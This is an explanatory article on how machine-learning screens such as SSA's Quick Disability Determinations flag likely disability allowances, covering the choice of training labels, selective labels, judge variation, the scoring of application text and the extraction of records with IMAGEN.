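# Screening disability claims with machine-learning classifiers, and which claims still need a human decision

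## How disability claims are decided and where a screen fits

A disability claim is an application for public benefits from a person whose illness or injury keeps them from working. In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) receives about two million a year, and for each one somebody has to collect medical records, read them and apply a legal test. A machine-learning classifier trained on past claims with known outcomes can estimate how likely a new claim is to end in an allowance, a decision that the claimant meets the legal definition of disability. An agency can use these estimates as a screen to pick out claims that look nearly certain to succeed. SSA has run a screen nationwide since 2008, so most of the evidence on how screens work is American.

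### Two programs, one legal test

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits through two programs. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) is for people who have paid Social Security tax on their earnings. An SSA booklet describes two work tests for SSDI, one on how recently the claimant worked and one on how long. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is for people with low income and few assets, whatever their work history, and it also covers disabled children. *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) puts the average SSDI payment at about $1,634 a month in 2026 and the maximum SSI payment at $994, with 16 million recipients across the two programs.

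Adults face the same medical test in both programs. *Disability Evaluation Under Social Security*, the Social Security Administration (SSA) guide for health professionals, gives the statutory definition of disability as the "inability to engage in any substantial gainful activity" because of a physical or mental impairment. Substantial gainful activity is, roughly, paid work above an earnings level that SSA sets. The impairment must be expected to end in death, or must have lasted or be expected to last at least twelve continuous months. Clinical or laboratory findings must establish the impairment; the claimant's own account of symptoms is not enough. SSA makes no partial awards, so a person who could manage half of a normal job gets either the full benefit or none.

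To apply the definition, examiners work through five questions in a fixed order and stop as soon as one of them settles the claim. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025) sets them out:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial gainful activity now? If so, SSA denies the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment, or combination of impairments, that lasts long enough? If not, SSA denies the claim.
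3. Does the impairment match, or equal in severity, an entry in SSA's published list of impairments (the "listings")? If so, SSA allows the claim without considering age, education or work experience.
4. Can the claimant still do their past work? If so, SSA denies the claim.
5. Can the claimant adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience? If so, SSA denies the claim. If not, SSA allows it.

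Before step 4, the examiner assesses the claimant's "residual functional capacity", which is what the person can still do despite the impairment. This includes how much they can lift, how long they can stand, and whether they can concentrate through a working day. Steps 4 and 5 both depend on that assessment.

An adult can therefore win only at step 3 or step 5, and the two kinds of winning claim look very different on paper, as two invented claimants show. Ruth is a 52-year-old electrician who has stopped working because she has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. ALS is in the listings, so SSA allows her claim at step 3 once her neurologist's report and test results are in the file. Carl is 57, left school at 15 and has loaded trucks ever since. He has worn discs in his lower back and diabetes that has numbed his feet, but even together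 these conditions are not severe enough to match a listing. The examiner finds that he can sit for most of a day, stand for two hours and lift ten pounds. He can't load trucks within those limits, so his claim goes to step 5, where his age, schooling and history of heavy labor count in his favor, and SSA allows it. A 35-year-old with the same conditions and a bookkeeping diploma would probably be denied.

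Ruth and Carl are equally disabled under the law. One diagnosis and its test results are almost enough to decide Ruth's claim, but Carl's depends on a judgment about how well he can function, and two careful examiners might disagree about that. A program that searches for near-certain allowances should therefore find Ruth's claim far more easily than Carl's.

### From the field office to federal court

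A claim starts at a Social Security Administration (SSA) field office, where staff check the nonmedical conditions, such as work history for SSDI or income and assets for SSI. The field office then sends the file to Disability Determination Services (DDS), a state agency funded by the federal government. The DDS requests records from the claimant's own doctors, and if those are missing or insufficient, it can pay an outside clinician for a "consultative examination." A disability examiner and a medical consultant, who is a physician or psychologist, usually decide the claim together. According to the SSA, the consultant usually has no contact with the claimant.

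A claimant who loses generally has 60 days to appeal. The first appeal is a reconsideration, in which a different DDS team reviews the case in much the same way. The second is a hearing before an administrative law judge (ALJ), an SSA official who hears the claim afresh. The claimant can submit new evidence, and the judge can call medical experts or subpoena witnesses and documents. A claimant who loses there can ask SSA's Appeals Council for review, and then sue in federal district court.

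The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives the traffic through the first three levels. (The federal fiscal year runs from October through September, so fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.)

| Level, fiscal 2025 | Received | Completed | Pending | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | 2,105,000 | 2,361,000 | 885,000 | 226 |
| Reconsideration | 648,000 | 605,000 | 370,000 | 241 |
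| ALJ hearing | 414,000 | 395,000 | 281,000 | 284 |

Someone who went through all three levels at these average speeds would wait 751 days, a little over two years, not counting the time it takes to file each appeal. A wrong denial (a denial given to someone who meets the legal definition) therefore seriously harms the claimant even when a judge eventually corrects it. A screen is normally applied at the start of this process, when the file reaches the DDS, and can save an allowable claimant at most that entire wait.

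### The backlog since 2024

Interest in screening rises as the queue of claims grows. According to the Social Security Administration (2025), the queue reached a record in June 2024, when more than 1.26 million initial claims were pending. Nearly 1.2 million were pending at the end of fiscal 2024, and initial decisions that year took an average of 231 days.

*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026), Newsroom America's account of results SSA announced in October, puts the fiscal 2026 backlog at 911,000, 23% below fiscal 2024. Average processing time fell by 40 days over the same two years. Subtracting that from the earlier 231 days gives about 191, close to the 194.7 days that SSA reported to Senator Collins for October 2025 through April 2026.

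Fewer claims are pending than in 2024, but all of the net improvement came in fiscal 2025, and the queue has been growing again since the spring. Pending claims had fallen to 830,000 by March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). They stood at 884,000 in July, according to an SSA release reprinted by the Cibola Citizen, and the full-year figure of 911,000 is higher than the previous year's 885,000.

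The reasons the initial backlog shrank are in dispute. SSA credits productivity, and the DDSs did complete about 256,000 more initial claims in fiscal 2025 than they received. But a drop in applications also shrinks the backlog, and Savin and colleagues, three professors of social work, cite an analysis by the Urban Institute, a research center, that found 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Denials rose too. DDSs have in recent years allowed somewhat more than a third of initial claims, and *In the Last Year, It's Gotten a Lot Worse*, the professors' longer study, cites the same institute's finding that the approval rate fell almost 3% in fiscal 2025, an unusually large change for one year. Denied claims leave the initial backlog just as allowed ones do, but some come back as appeals. SSA's table shows that the agency received more requests for reconsideration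 and more requests for hearings in fiscal 2025 than it completed, so both of those backlogs grew.

Staffing changes make the situation harder to interpret. By Savin and colleagues' count, SSA cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13% of its workforce. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative issues at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports a 13% loss of ALJs in one year, the largest on record, which left SSA with fewer judges than at any time in at least two decades. These are federal employees, but the people who make initial decisions mostly work for the states, and the Congressional Research Service puts their number at about 13,700 in fiscal 2025. In March 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that it would move medical reviews of existing beneficiaries from the DDSs to a federal unit so that the states could concentrate on new claims.

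Savin and colleagues interviewed 52 advocates at 32 nonprofits, who described files stuck because there were too few staff and terminally ill clients who died before their benefits came. These interviews establish that such cases happen but not how often, since advocates mostly see the claims that have gone wrong. SSA's own statistics might have settled more of this, but in June 2025 the agency removed several of them, including disability processing times, from its website. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities adds that if fewer staff lead to worse decisions, the drop in quality will be harder to see than a longer wait. Similarly, if a screen speeds up decisions, the benefit will appear in the published averages within months, while any harm to accuracy could go unnoticed for years.

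### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of accuracy

The classifier gives each claim a numerical score, which should rise with the chance of allowance. The agency then picks a threshold and flags every claim that scores at or above it as very likely to be allowed. The remaining claims are called non-obvious, which means only that they scored below the threshold.

Two measures describe how well the flags work. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are correctly allowable. Coverage is the share of all allowable claims that the screen manages to flag. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and always costs some coverage or leaves it where it was. Suppose that 1,000 claims come in and 360 of them meet the legal definition. With invented but plausible numbers, two thresholds might compare like this:

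| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 60 | 200 |
| Flagged and allowable | 57 | 170 |
| Flagged by mistake | 3 | 30 |
| Precision | 95% | 85% |
| Coverage | 16% | 47% |
| Allowable but not flagged | 303 | 190 |

As the bottom row shows, the screen leaves 940 claims unflagged at the high threshold, and 303 of those, nearly a third, deserve allowance. Carl's is probably one of them. A missing flag is thus very weak evidence against a claim, even if the screen's precision is excellent. An agency that denied claims because they weren't flagged would wrongly deny hundreds of every thousand claimants.

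### Three uses of a flag

What a mistaken flag costs depends on what the agency does next, and there are three main possibilities.

A priority-only screen moves flagged claims to the front of the queue, where a person decides them as usual. SSA's national screen, Quick Disability Determinations (QDD), works this way. If the classifier flags a claim by mistake, the examiner and the consultant still read the file and can deny it, so the main harm is that the claim was decided ahead of others. The benefit is limited because reordering a queue does not shorten it. Suppose the 60 flagged claims in the example get decisions in 20 days instead of 190. If staffing and the work per claim stay the same, the other 940 claimants each wait about 11 days longer. That may be a good trade when the 60 include people like Ruth, who may not live through an ordinary wait, but the 940 include 303 claimants with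 equally valid claims.

With a reduced-review screen, an examiner can allow a flagged claim without a medical consultant. Consultants can then spend more time on harder files, which may also help unflagged claimants. But the examiner is now the only person who might catch a mistake in a flagged claim, and catching it depends largely on whether the examiner reads the file or just accepts the flag.

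Automatic allowance also removes the examiner, so the score alone triggers the award. It saves the most labor, but every mistaken flag becomes a wrong allowance, an award to someone who does not meet the legal definition of disability. At three per thousand, the 2.1 million claims of fiscal 2025 would produce about 6,300 wrong allowances, each paying a monthly benefit, perhaps for years. SSA rechecks people already receiving benefits, but it completed only 401,000 full medical reviews in fiscal 2025, among 16 million recipients.

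Human teams also make wrong allowances, so the 6,300 should be compared with their error rate, not with zero. The agency already pays some claimants before it is certain they qualify. Under SSI, it can find a claimant "presumptively disabled" and pay for up to six months while the formal decision is pending, and a claimant later found not to be disabled need not return the money. SSDI has no such provision. Unlike an automatic allowance, which would itself decide the claim, presumptive payments are temporary and a person still makes the decision.

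An argument that works for one use may fail for another. A classifier with 85% precision could be good enough for ordering a queue but indefensible for issuing awards. The worry that a computer is deciding who is disabled applies fully to automatic allowance but hardly at all to a screen that only sets priority, where the more serious complaint is about whose claims it passes over. The law on who may decide a claim also matters more as human involvement decreases. None of the three uses lets the software deny a claim, and unflagged claims go to an examiner and a medical consultant as usual.

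## Choosing the outcome the classifier predicts

Each past claim in a classifier's training data has a label that records its outcome, and the screen's builders must choose which outcome to record. A "likely allowance" could be a claim that SSA allows at the first decision, one that it allows quickly, one that succeeds eventually (if necessary on appeal), or one whose claimant truly meets the legal definition of disability. These outcomes differ for many claimants, so a classifier trained to predict one may predict another poorly.

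### Four meanings of a likely allowance

Ruth, the electrician with ALS, counts as a success on all four. Carl, the truck loader with the bad back and numb feet, is harder. Suppose a different examiner judges him able to stand for six hours and lift fifty pounds. The DDS then denies his claim because he could do other jobs. He appeals, and an ALJ who sees how limited he really is allows it. Denise has the same age, conditions and work history as Carl and gets the same denial, but she never appeals. Paul gets an allowance after five months because his doctor's report overstated his limits.

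| | Ruth | Carl | Denise | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed at the first decision | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Allowed quickly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Allowed eventually | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meets the legal definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first-decision label is the easiest to collect, since nearly every claim has one within months. But a classifier trained on it learns to imitate the DDSs' decisions, including their mistakes. Carl and Denise are recorded as denials in the training data, so later claimants who resemble them get low scores.

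A label for quick allowance also depends on how fast claims are processed. SSA's national screen, QDD, has a similar target. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), the QDD model screens for claims where a favorable decision is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available. That target is sensible for a priority-only screen, because moving a claim to the front of the queue helps little if its records take months to arrive. But speed depends partly on hospitals' records departments and DDS staffing. The task force reports that first decisions took an average of 110 days in 2017, less than half as long as in 2024. A label such as "allowed within 60 days" would probably have marked fewer claims as successes in 2024 than in 2017, although the claimants were no less disabled.

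The eventual-allowance label counts Carl's claim as allowed because he won on appeal, but it still misses Denise. The label also takes years to collect, so the training data are always somewhat out of date. SSA uses a narrower version at the hearing level, where every claimant has already appealed. Its PATH model identifies cases that are likely to win and refers them to judges or senior adjudicators for early review.

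The last row of the table is the legally relevant outcome, but no database contains it. An agency could approximate it by having experts decide a sample of claims from scratch with complete evidence. This would be expensive, and the results would be no more accurate than the experts' decisions.

The choice of label matters less for some purposes than the table suggests. In *Outcome Variation in the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, SSA economist Meseguer (2013) studied claims filed from 1997 through 2004 across 181 diagnoses. Diagnoses with a high chance of allowance at the first decision also tended to have a high chance on appeal. A classifier that used only the diagnosis would therefore rank claims in much the same order under either label. The label matters more for distinguishing people who share a diagnosis, such as Carl and a 35-year-old bookkeeper with the same worn discs.

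### What earlier proposals set out to find

In September 2003, SSA's commissioner, Jo Anne Barnhart, presented a plan to a House subcommittee. A claim that went through every stage of appeal then took an average of 628 days to reach the agency's final decision. SSA's *Commissioner Barnhart Presents Her Approach to Improving the Disability Determination Process* (2003) describes a "quick decision" step for people who were obviously disabled, such as those with ALS, end-stage renal disease or aggressive cancers. Units of medical experts in SSA's regional offices would find these claims and approve them before they reached a state DDS. Barnhart had little need to choose among the four outcomes, because they are nearly the same for people like Ruth. QDD later used a predictive model to find the claims and left the decision with the DDSs.

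*An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019) describes a model used at a later stage, when claimants are waiting for a hearing. Ray and Sklar had both been senior SSA executives responsible for hearings and appeals, and the hearing queue had recently peaked at more than a million people. The "naïve Bayes" model treats each characteristic of a claim as a separate clue and combines the clues into a probability of allowance. Managers moved the likeliest allowances to the front of the queue, and the adjudicators never saw the probabilities. This screen could help Carl only after the DDS had denied his claim and he had asked for a hearing.

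If a builder labels every dismissed appeal as a failed claim, the classifier learns to treat people who were too ill to attend their hearings as not disabled. A second model that Ray and Sklar describe searched for people who deserved an allowance but whose appeals SSA had dismissed on procedural grounds. Most of these claimants, they write, were too impaired to meet the procedural demands of the hearing process. Dismissals are common. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, counted just over a million at the hearing level from fiscal 2007 through 2015.

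Favorable decisions can also be wrong. SSA once encouraged senior attorneys in its hearing offices to allow strong claims without a hearing. According to Ray and Sklar, controls on the program weakened while pressure to approve claims grew, until the attorneys issued 54,186 favorable decisions in 2010. Reviewers later found a significant number of errors. A classifier trained on that year's outcomes would treat all those allowances as correct.

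The National Academy of Social Insurance task force's April 2025 report proposes the most ambitious target. The task force wants SSA to use AI to "identify claims with a high probability of being eventually allowed," with a person still making the decision. Some of these would be claims that an examiner would deny today but could allow at the first decision after a closer look or with more medical evidence. The task force estimates that 48% of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an allowance, and that many other applicants who might have won drop out.

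The task force also argues that early allowances could save money. Better first reviews may cost the DDSs more, but claims they allow at the start never reach an appeal, and ALJ hearings are especially expensive. The report doesn't estimate the added cost or the saving in dollars. The saving also depends on whether the claimant would appeal a denial. Allowing Carl's claim at the first decision spares SSA a hearing, but Denise wouldn't appeal, so allowing hers costs the agency the extra review and her benefits and saves it nothing, although the law entitles her to the money just as much. A screen that SSA tuned to reduce appeal costs would therefore favor people who would have appealed.

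### Why denials get reversed

The task force calculated the 48% figure from a table in SSA's budget request for fiscal 2024. The figure covers only denials that claimants appealed, and it would have been much higher a generation ago. Meseguer's figures cover workers who applied for SSDI alone from 1997 through 2004. The DDSs allowed 45% of them at the first decision, and 63% of the workers they denied then appealed. Adding up the allowances at every later stage shows that 71% of those who appealed eventually won, which brought the overall allowance rate to 70%.

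Part of the gap between 71% and 48% may come from differences between the claimants, since Meseguer's table leaves out anyone who also applied for SSI. Judges have also become stricter; GAO found their average allowance rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015. A classifier trained on eventual outcomes from one decade could badly overestimate applicants' chances of allowance in the next.

A reversal does not prove that the first denial was wrong. Meseguer points out that many impairments worsen over time and that claimants can add medical evidence at every stage. By the time of the hearing, they are also much more likely to have a lawyer, and the judge is often the first decision-maker they meet in person. Ray and Sklar add that delay can change the result, because the rules become more generous at certain ages, such as 55. Someone the DDS correctly denies at 53 might win at 55 with the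 same medical condition.

The eventual-allowance label marks that person as a success, but allowing the claim at 53 because of the screen would have been wrong. The task force's proposal therefore works for claims that the DDS misjudged or decided on an incomplete file, but not for claims that became allowable only later. The 48% figure includes both kinds. A builder could separate many of them by the date the judge found the disability began. If that date falls after the first denial, the denial was probably right when the DDS made it.

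### The same claim before two judges

A label taken from a hearing decision depends partly on which judge heard the case. GAO analyzed about 3.3 million decisions by administrative law judges from fiscal 2007 through 2015, controlling for the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office, local unemployment and other factors. It estimated that a typical claim had a 42% chance of allowance before a strict judge (5th percentile) and an 88% chance before a generous one (95th percentile). At those rates, the two judges would decide at least 46 of every 100 typical claims differently.

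GAO's data did not include the severity of the impairment or the physical demands of past work, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between claims. But SSA generally assigns cases at random to the judges in an area, which makes it unlikely that the strict judges received weaker claims. The gap is also smaller among less extreme judges, with an estimated range of 20 points across the middle half.

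Wide differences persist in more recent figures. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers judges who closed more than 200 cases in fiscal 2023. Their allowance rates ranged from 6% to 95%, and one hearing office had one judge at 91% and another at 21%. Unlike GAO's estimates, these rates are not adjusted for the mix of claims. The inspector general's staff interviewed 27 hearing-office employees about the differences. Twelve said that judges can interpret the same evidence differently, and nine mentioned claimants' access to health care, since people with better care tend to have fuller files.

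The inspector general warns that an unusual allowance rate does not show that a judge's decisions are wrong. SSA's Appeals Council agreed with most of the 24 highest- and lowest-allowing judges more than 70% of the time. That is only modestly reassuring, because the council reviews whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the judge made a legal error. When the evidence is mixed, two judges could decide the same claim in opposite ways and the council could agree with both. Such a claim may have no single correct label for a classifier to predict.

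Random disagreement among judges does limited damage to a screen that looks for near-certain allowances. A classifier trained on many judges' decisions learns something like their average, so a type of claim that half of them allow will score around 50%, well below any threshold for an obvious allowance. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because the classifier reproduces them. If most examiners and judges underestimate a certain kind of limitation, the classifier will underestimate it too. The opportunities for such mistakes have grown. GAO reports that 49% of SSA's disability decisions in 2014 were made at steps 4 and 5, where judgment matters most, up from 29% in 2000.

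### Estimates of wrong allowances and wrong denials

Disagreement between judges shows that some decisions must be doubtful, but not which ones. *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004) estimates error rates using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. For respondents who applied for SSDI or SSI between 1992 and 1996, it compares SSA's final decision, after any appeals, with whether the person reported being disabled. Neither source is fully reliable, so the paper treats both as noisy but unbiased signs of a true condition that nobody observes. It estimates that about 20% of the people who received benefits were not disabled, and that about 60% of those SSA turned down were disabled.

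The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that self-reports of disability are unbiased. People who have applied for disability benefits have reasons to describe themselves as disabled, even to a survey interviewer. They may also answer honestly and still fail the legal test, which requires that they be unable to do either their past jobs or other work. Both problems would make wrong denials look more common than they are and wrong allowances less common. The same economists built a statistical rule from objective health measures that made significantly fewer errors than SSA did, but they counted its errors against the same estimate of true disability.

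In *Disability Insurance*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) matched survey answers to administrative records and also found that wrong denials are widespread. Women with a work disability were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than men with one, after controlling for health conditions, occupation and demographics. The difference arose because SSA assessed the women as having more capacity left for work. A classifier would learn this kind of shared mistake from past decisions.

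Low and Pistaferri's comparison still relies on a survey to identify who is work-disabled. It is more reliable than an overall error rate, though, because exaggeration that is equally common among men and women would largely cancel out. The comparison would be misleading if men and women with the same limitations tend to describe them differently.

If 700 of 1,000 claims end in allowance, as in Meseguer's data, the 2004 error rates imply that roughly 140 of the allowances and 180 of the 300 denials would be wrong. The final outcome would then mislabel nearly a third of all claims. The two samples differ, and self-reports may well inflate the number of wrong denials, so the real share could be a good deal lower. The errors probably cluster among claims like Carl's, so they are a bigger problem for the task force's proposal than for a screen meant only to identify people like Ruth.

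### Claimants who give up

Denise's label is unreliable because nobody tested her claim on appeal. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. An outcome exists only for people who took a particular step, and those people may differ from everyone else. In Meseguer's data, 37% of the people who lost at the first decision never appealed, and others stopped after losing the reconsideration. Together they account for a quarter of all claims, and no judge saw any of them. Meseguer put the people who never appealed in a separate category from those who appealed and lost. A builder who merges the two groups assumes that everyone who never appealed would have lost.

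An invented example shows how much this assumption can distort the label. The DDS denies 1,000 claims. Half of the claimants live near a legal aid office, and they are much more likely to appeal than the other half, who live far from one. In both groups, 48% of appeals succeed, a rate set to match the task force's estimate.

| | Near legal aid | Far from legal aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied at the first decision | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
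| Appeal | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Win on appeal | 192 | 48 | 240 |
| Share labeled "eventually allowed" | 38% | 10% | 24% |
| Share who could win, if 48% of those who gave up would have won | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Share who could win, if 20% of those who gave up would have won | 42% | 26% | 34% |

The agency's records contain only the first four rows. If it counts every unappealed denial as a failure, its classifier will predict that people far from legal aid are about a quarter as likely to succeed as the others. The records would look the same whether these people's claims were exactly as strong, as in the fifth row, or somewhat weaker on average, as in the sixth.

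The same gap keeps the agency from measuring the finished screen's precision accurately. Suppose the screen flags 200 of these 1,000 claims. Half of the flagged claimants appealed, and 80 of those 100 won. If the agency counts the 100 who didn't appeal as losses, the screen's precision is 40%. If it leaves them out, precision is 80%. The true figure could be anything from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of them would have won.

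The evidence is mixed on whether claimants who give up have weaker claims. Meseguer suggests that people with the strongest evidence may be the most likely to appeal, partly because lawyers choose clients who have a good chance of winning. On that account, the people who give up have weaker claims on average. But the dismissed claimants in Ray and Sklar had strong claims and failed because they were too ill to follow the procedure. Illness could just as easily stop someone from filing an appeal at all. GAO found that claimants with a representative won at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Representatives may win cases that would otherwise fail, choose better cases, or both.

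SSA could find out by drawing a random sample of unappealed denials, collecting any missing medical records and having new teams decide the claims. It already reviews some denials for errors, but it uses a model to pick the ones most likely to be wrong, so the results are weak evidence about the rest. The task force notes that when SSA checks the DDSs' allowances, it works from the file that the DDS assembled. A review of denials limited to that file would miss any evidence that the DDS never requested.

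## Turning applications and medical records into a score

SSA's national screen, QDD, scores a claim almost entirely from the words on the application. Most of the medical records used to decide the claim arrive later, after the DDS asks for them. Software that read those records might find many more allowable claims, perhaps including Carl's. But it would have to use notes that doctors wrote for other reasons to infer what a patient can still do.

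### How QDD scores an application

The Social Security Administration (SSA) commissioned a 2023 study by the research firm Abt Associates to look for unintended inequity in the QDD screen. The study also documents how the QDD model works. According to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*, Abt found differences between groups of claimants but could not establish whether they reflected bias.

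The model divides applicants into four populations and treats each separately, so a word such as "stroke" can count for more in one group than in another. More than 99% of the inputs are text terms from the application forms, where claimants describe their conditions, medicines, treatment and past jobs. The model uses these terms to produce one score for allowance and another for processing time. It then adds the two in fixed proportions, and SSA compares the result with the threshold.

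An invented example shows how logistic regression, a standard method that may differ in detail from SSA's, can turn words into a score. Each term has a weight learned from past claims. The program adds the weights to a starting value and converts the total, *t*, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−t).

| Term on the form | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" | +2.9 | |
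| "riluzole" (a drug for ALS) | +0.8 | |
| "falling" | +0.1 | |
| "back pain" | | −0.5 |
| "diabetes" | | −0.2 |
| "numb feet" | | +0.2 |
| Total | 3.2 | −1.1 |
| Estimated chance of allowance | 96% | 25% |

The starting value alone gives 35%, close to the share of initial claims that the DDSs allow. "Back pain" lowers Carl's score because, in this example, most people who wrote it were denied at the first decision. Many of them had milder back trouble than Carl, but the form contains little that the program can use to distinguish his claim from theirs.

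Suppose Ruth leaves out a letter and writes "amyotropic." A person would hardly notice, but a program that matches exact terms would treat it as a different word. If the misspelling never appeared in the training data, it has no weight, and Ruth's estimate falls to 57%. If a few earlier applicants made the same mistake, it has a weight, but training methods commonly pull the weights of rare terms toward zero because a handful of cases is weak evidence. With a weight of +1.4 instead of +2.9, her estimate would be 85%. Either estimate could fall below the threshold, even though her claim should obviously be allowed.

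A builder can reduce the problem by correcting spelling before scoring, or by mapping "ALS," "Lou Gehrig's disease" and the full name to one code. But an automatic spelling checker may replace an unfamiliar disease name with a common one.

The second score changes what a flag means. Suppose the combined score is 70% of the allowance score plus 30% of a speed score, with a threshold of 0.90:

| | Allowance score | Speed score | Combined | Flagged |
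|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Another claimant with ALS, records at a closed clinic | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.79 | No |
| Claimant with a slightly weaker case, records ready | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Yes |

The second claimant has a stronger case than the third but still is not flagged. The combined number is also not a probability of allowance, so Ruth's 0.94 does not mean a 94% chance. A reduced-review screen or an automatic allowance would need to use the allowance score alone.

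The law also limits what an application can show, since a claimant's own account of symptoms can't establish an impairment. A diagnosis or a medical opinion can't establish one either, according to SSA's slides from the opening session of an April 2026 workshop that the National Academies held for the agency on AI in medical records, published in *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026). Establishing an impairment requires clinical or laboratory findings from a licensed physician or another approved type of clinician.

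QDD therefore relies on information that can't prove a claim, since anyone can type "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" into a form. This does little harm while an examiner still collects the neurologist's report before deciding, but it rules out issuing awards on the application text alone.

### Getting the records sooner

A screen that uses medical evidence can't score a claim until the evidence arrives. According to the National Academies slides, some providers send records through an automated exchange, some upload them to an SSA portal, and others mail or fax paper. Format matters as well as speed. An electronic record may store a blood test as a labeled number with a date, but a fax is a picture of a page that software must first convert to text. SSA already uses AI to read handwritten entries on some standard forms, according to its inventory of AI uses (Social Security Administration,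 2024).

SSA is connecting to TEFCA, a national framework that lets separate health-record networks exchange data under common rules. The connection was still in testing in February 2026, according to Hoodline's *Social Security Plugs Into Health Data Superhighway to Speed Disability Payouts* (2026). By August, SSA was expanding its use of electronic sharing, and *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official as saying the agency could get "complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes."

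The network is growing quickly. Olsen (2026), in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*, reported a sharp rise in records exchanged and a new federal contract to oversee the rules. The health systems of the Department of Veterans Affairs and the military joined in November, and Pennic (2026), in *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*, put the number of connected clinical sites at more than 110,000.

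If most records arrived within minutes, SSA could use medical evidence to screen claims from the start, which would remove one of the main reasons for relying on the application form. But "complete" records would include only those from connected providers. If Carl's main doctor works at a small clinic outside the network, a fast search may return two emergency-room visits and nothing about his feet.

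Faster exchange could also make QDD's processing-time score outdated. A model trained when a hospital took two months to send records would keep giving that hospital's patients low speed scores after the hospital connected, until SSA retrained it.

Live records can also differ from the historical data used to test a model. At the April workshop, Vincent Liu, chief data officer of Kaiser Permanente's medical group, described how Kaiser tested a program that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Before showing staff any alerts, Kaiser ran the program in "silent mode" on live data, and found and fixed data-quality problems. SSA could do the same with a screen that reads records, scoring incoming claims for several months without showing anyone the scores.

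### What IMAGEN does

SSA already has a tool for processing medical evidence, Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN). It uses natural language processing, software methods for analyzing ordinary text, to turn records into searchable data. *IMAGEN How Skeptical I Am* (2021), a post on Social Security News, a blog about the agency, quotes an account of what IMAGEN could do at the time. An examiner with thousands of pages could search for pathology reports, diagnoses or laboratory results severe enough to meet a listing. The search recognized synonyms and abbreviations, so a query for ALS should also find the full name. IMAGEN could also suggest which listings to consider.

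IMAGEN mostly finds and displays evidence. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* also emphasizes finding and organizing clinical content, but it mentions "predictive analytics" too. ACT-IAC is a group that brings together government and the technology industry. SSA's inventory calls IMAGEN a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance," and a federal data catalog entry updated in January 2025, *Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation*, refers to automated decision support. None of these descriptions says that IMAGEN estimates a claim's chance of allowance, as QDD does.

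Suggesting a listing comes closest to a prediction, because a claimant who meets one is approved at step 3. For Ruth's claim, the examiner could use the suggestion to see which criteria to check and where the evidence is. It would help little with Carl's claim, because he doesn't meet any listing. The lack of a suggestion should not count against him. SSA's workshop slides describe the listings as a "screen in" step, and SSA never denies a claim just because the claimant fails to meet one.

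The number of examiners using IMAGEN in 2026 is unclear. According to the 2021 account, it was in use in 17 states. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology, is investing $1.98 million in improvements to IMAGEN and SSA's case processing system, starting in October 2024. The fund's project page, *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, lists the project as active but gives no number of users and no measured gain in accuracy.

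The planned improvements include giving examiners information about occupations and flagging possible problems in the reasons they write for a decision. Both would help with claims like Carl's. If an examiner writes that Carl can stand for two hours a day but denies his claim because he could work as a security guard, the examiner might get a warning that the job requires more standing. The program would be checking the examiner's reasoning rather than predicting the outcome.

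### Extracting what a person can still do

Diagnoses are much easier to find in a medical record than functional limits, because they have standard names and billing codes. A limit such as "can stand for about twenty minutes before his feet hurt" has no code of its own, and a doctor may write it in any words or leave it out. Yet residual functional capacity, which decides steps 4 and 5, consists of facts like this.

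SSA has worked on the problem with NIH, the US government's medical research agency, for more than a decade. An early tool, finished in June 2014, sorted whole documents into categories and helped SSA find cases with specific issues. NIH trained it on labeled legal documents and tested more than 10,000 combinations of settings to improve it. Later work tried to find the particular phrases that describe what a patient can do.

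A physical therapist's note might read, "Walks 50 feet with rolling walker, needs help on stairs." A useful program has to identify walking and climbing stairs as activities, attach the distance to walking, and recognize the walker and the help as assistance. *A comprehensive study of mobility functioning information in clinical notes* (Thieu, Maldonado, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset built for this task from 400 physical therapy notes at NIH's hospital, in which two experts marked 14,281 phrases. The best system reached an F1 score, which combines the share of the program's extractions that are correct with the share of the real phrases it finds, of 84.9%. The two experts agreed with each other at 92.3%.

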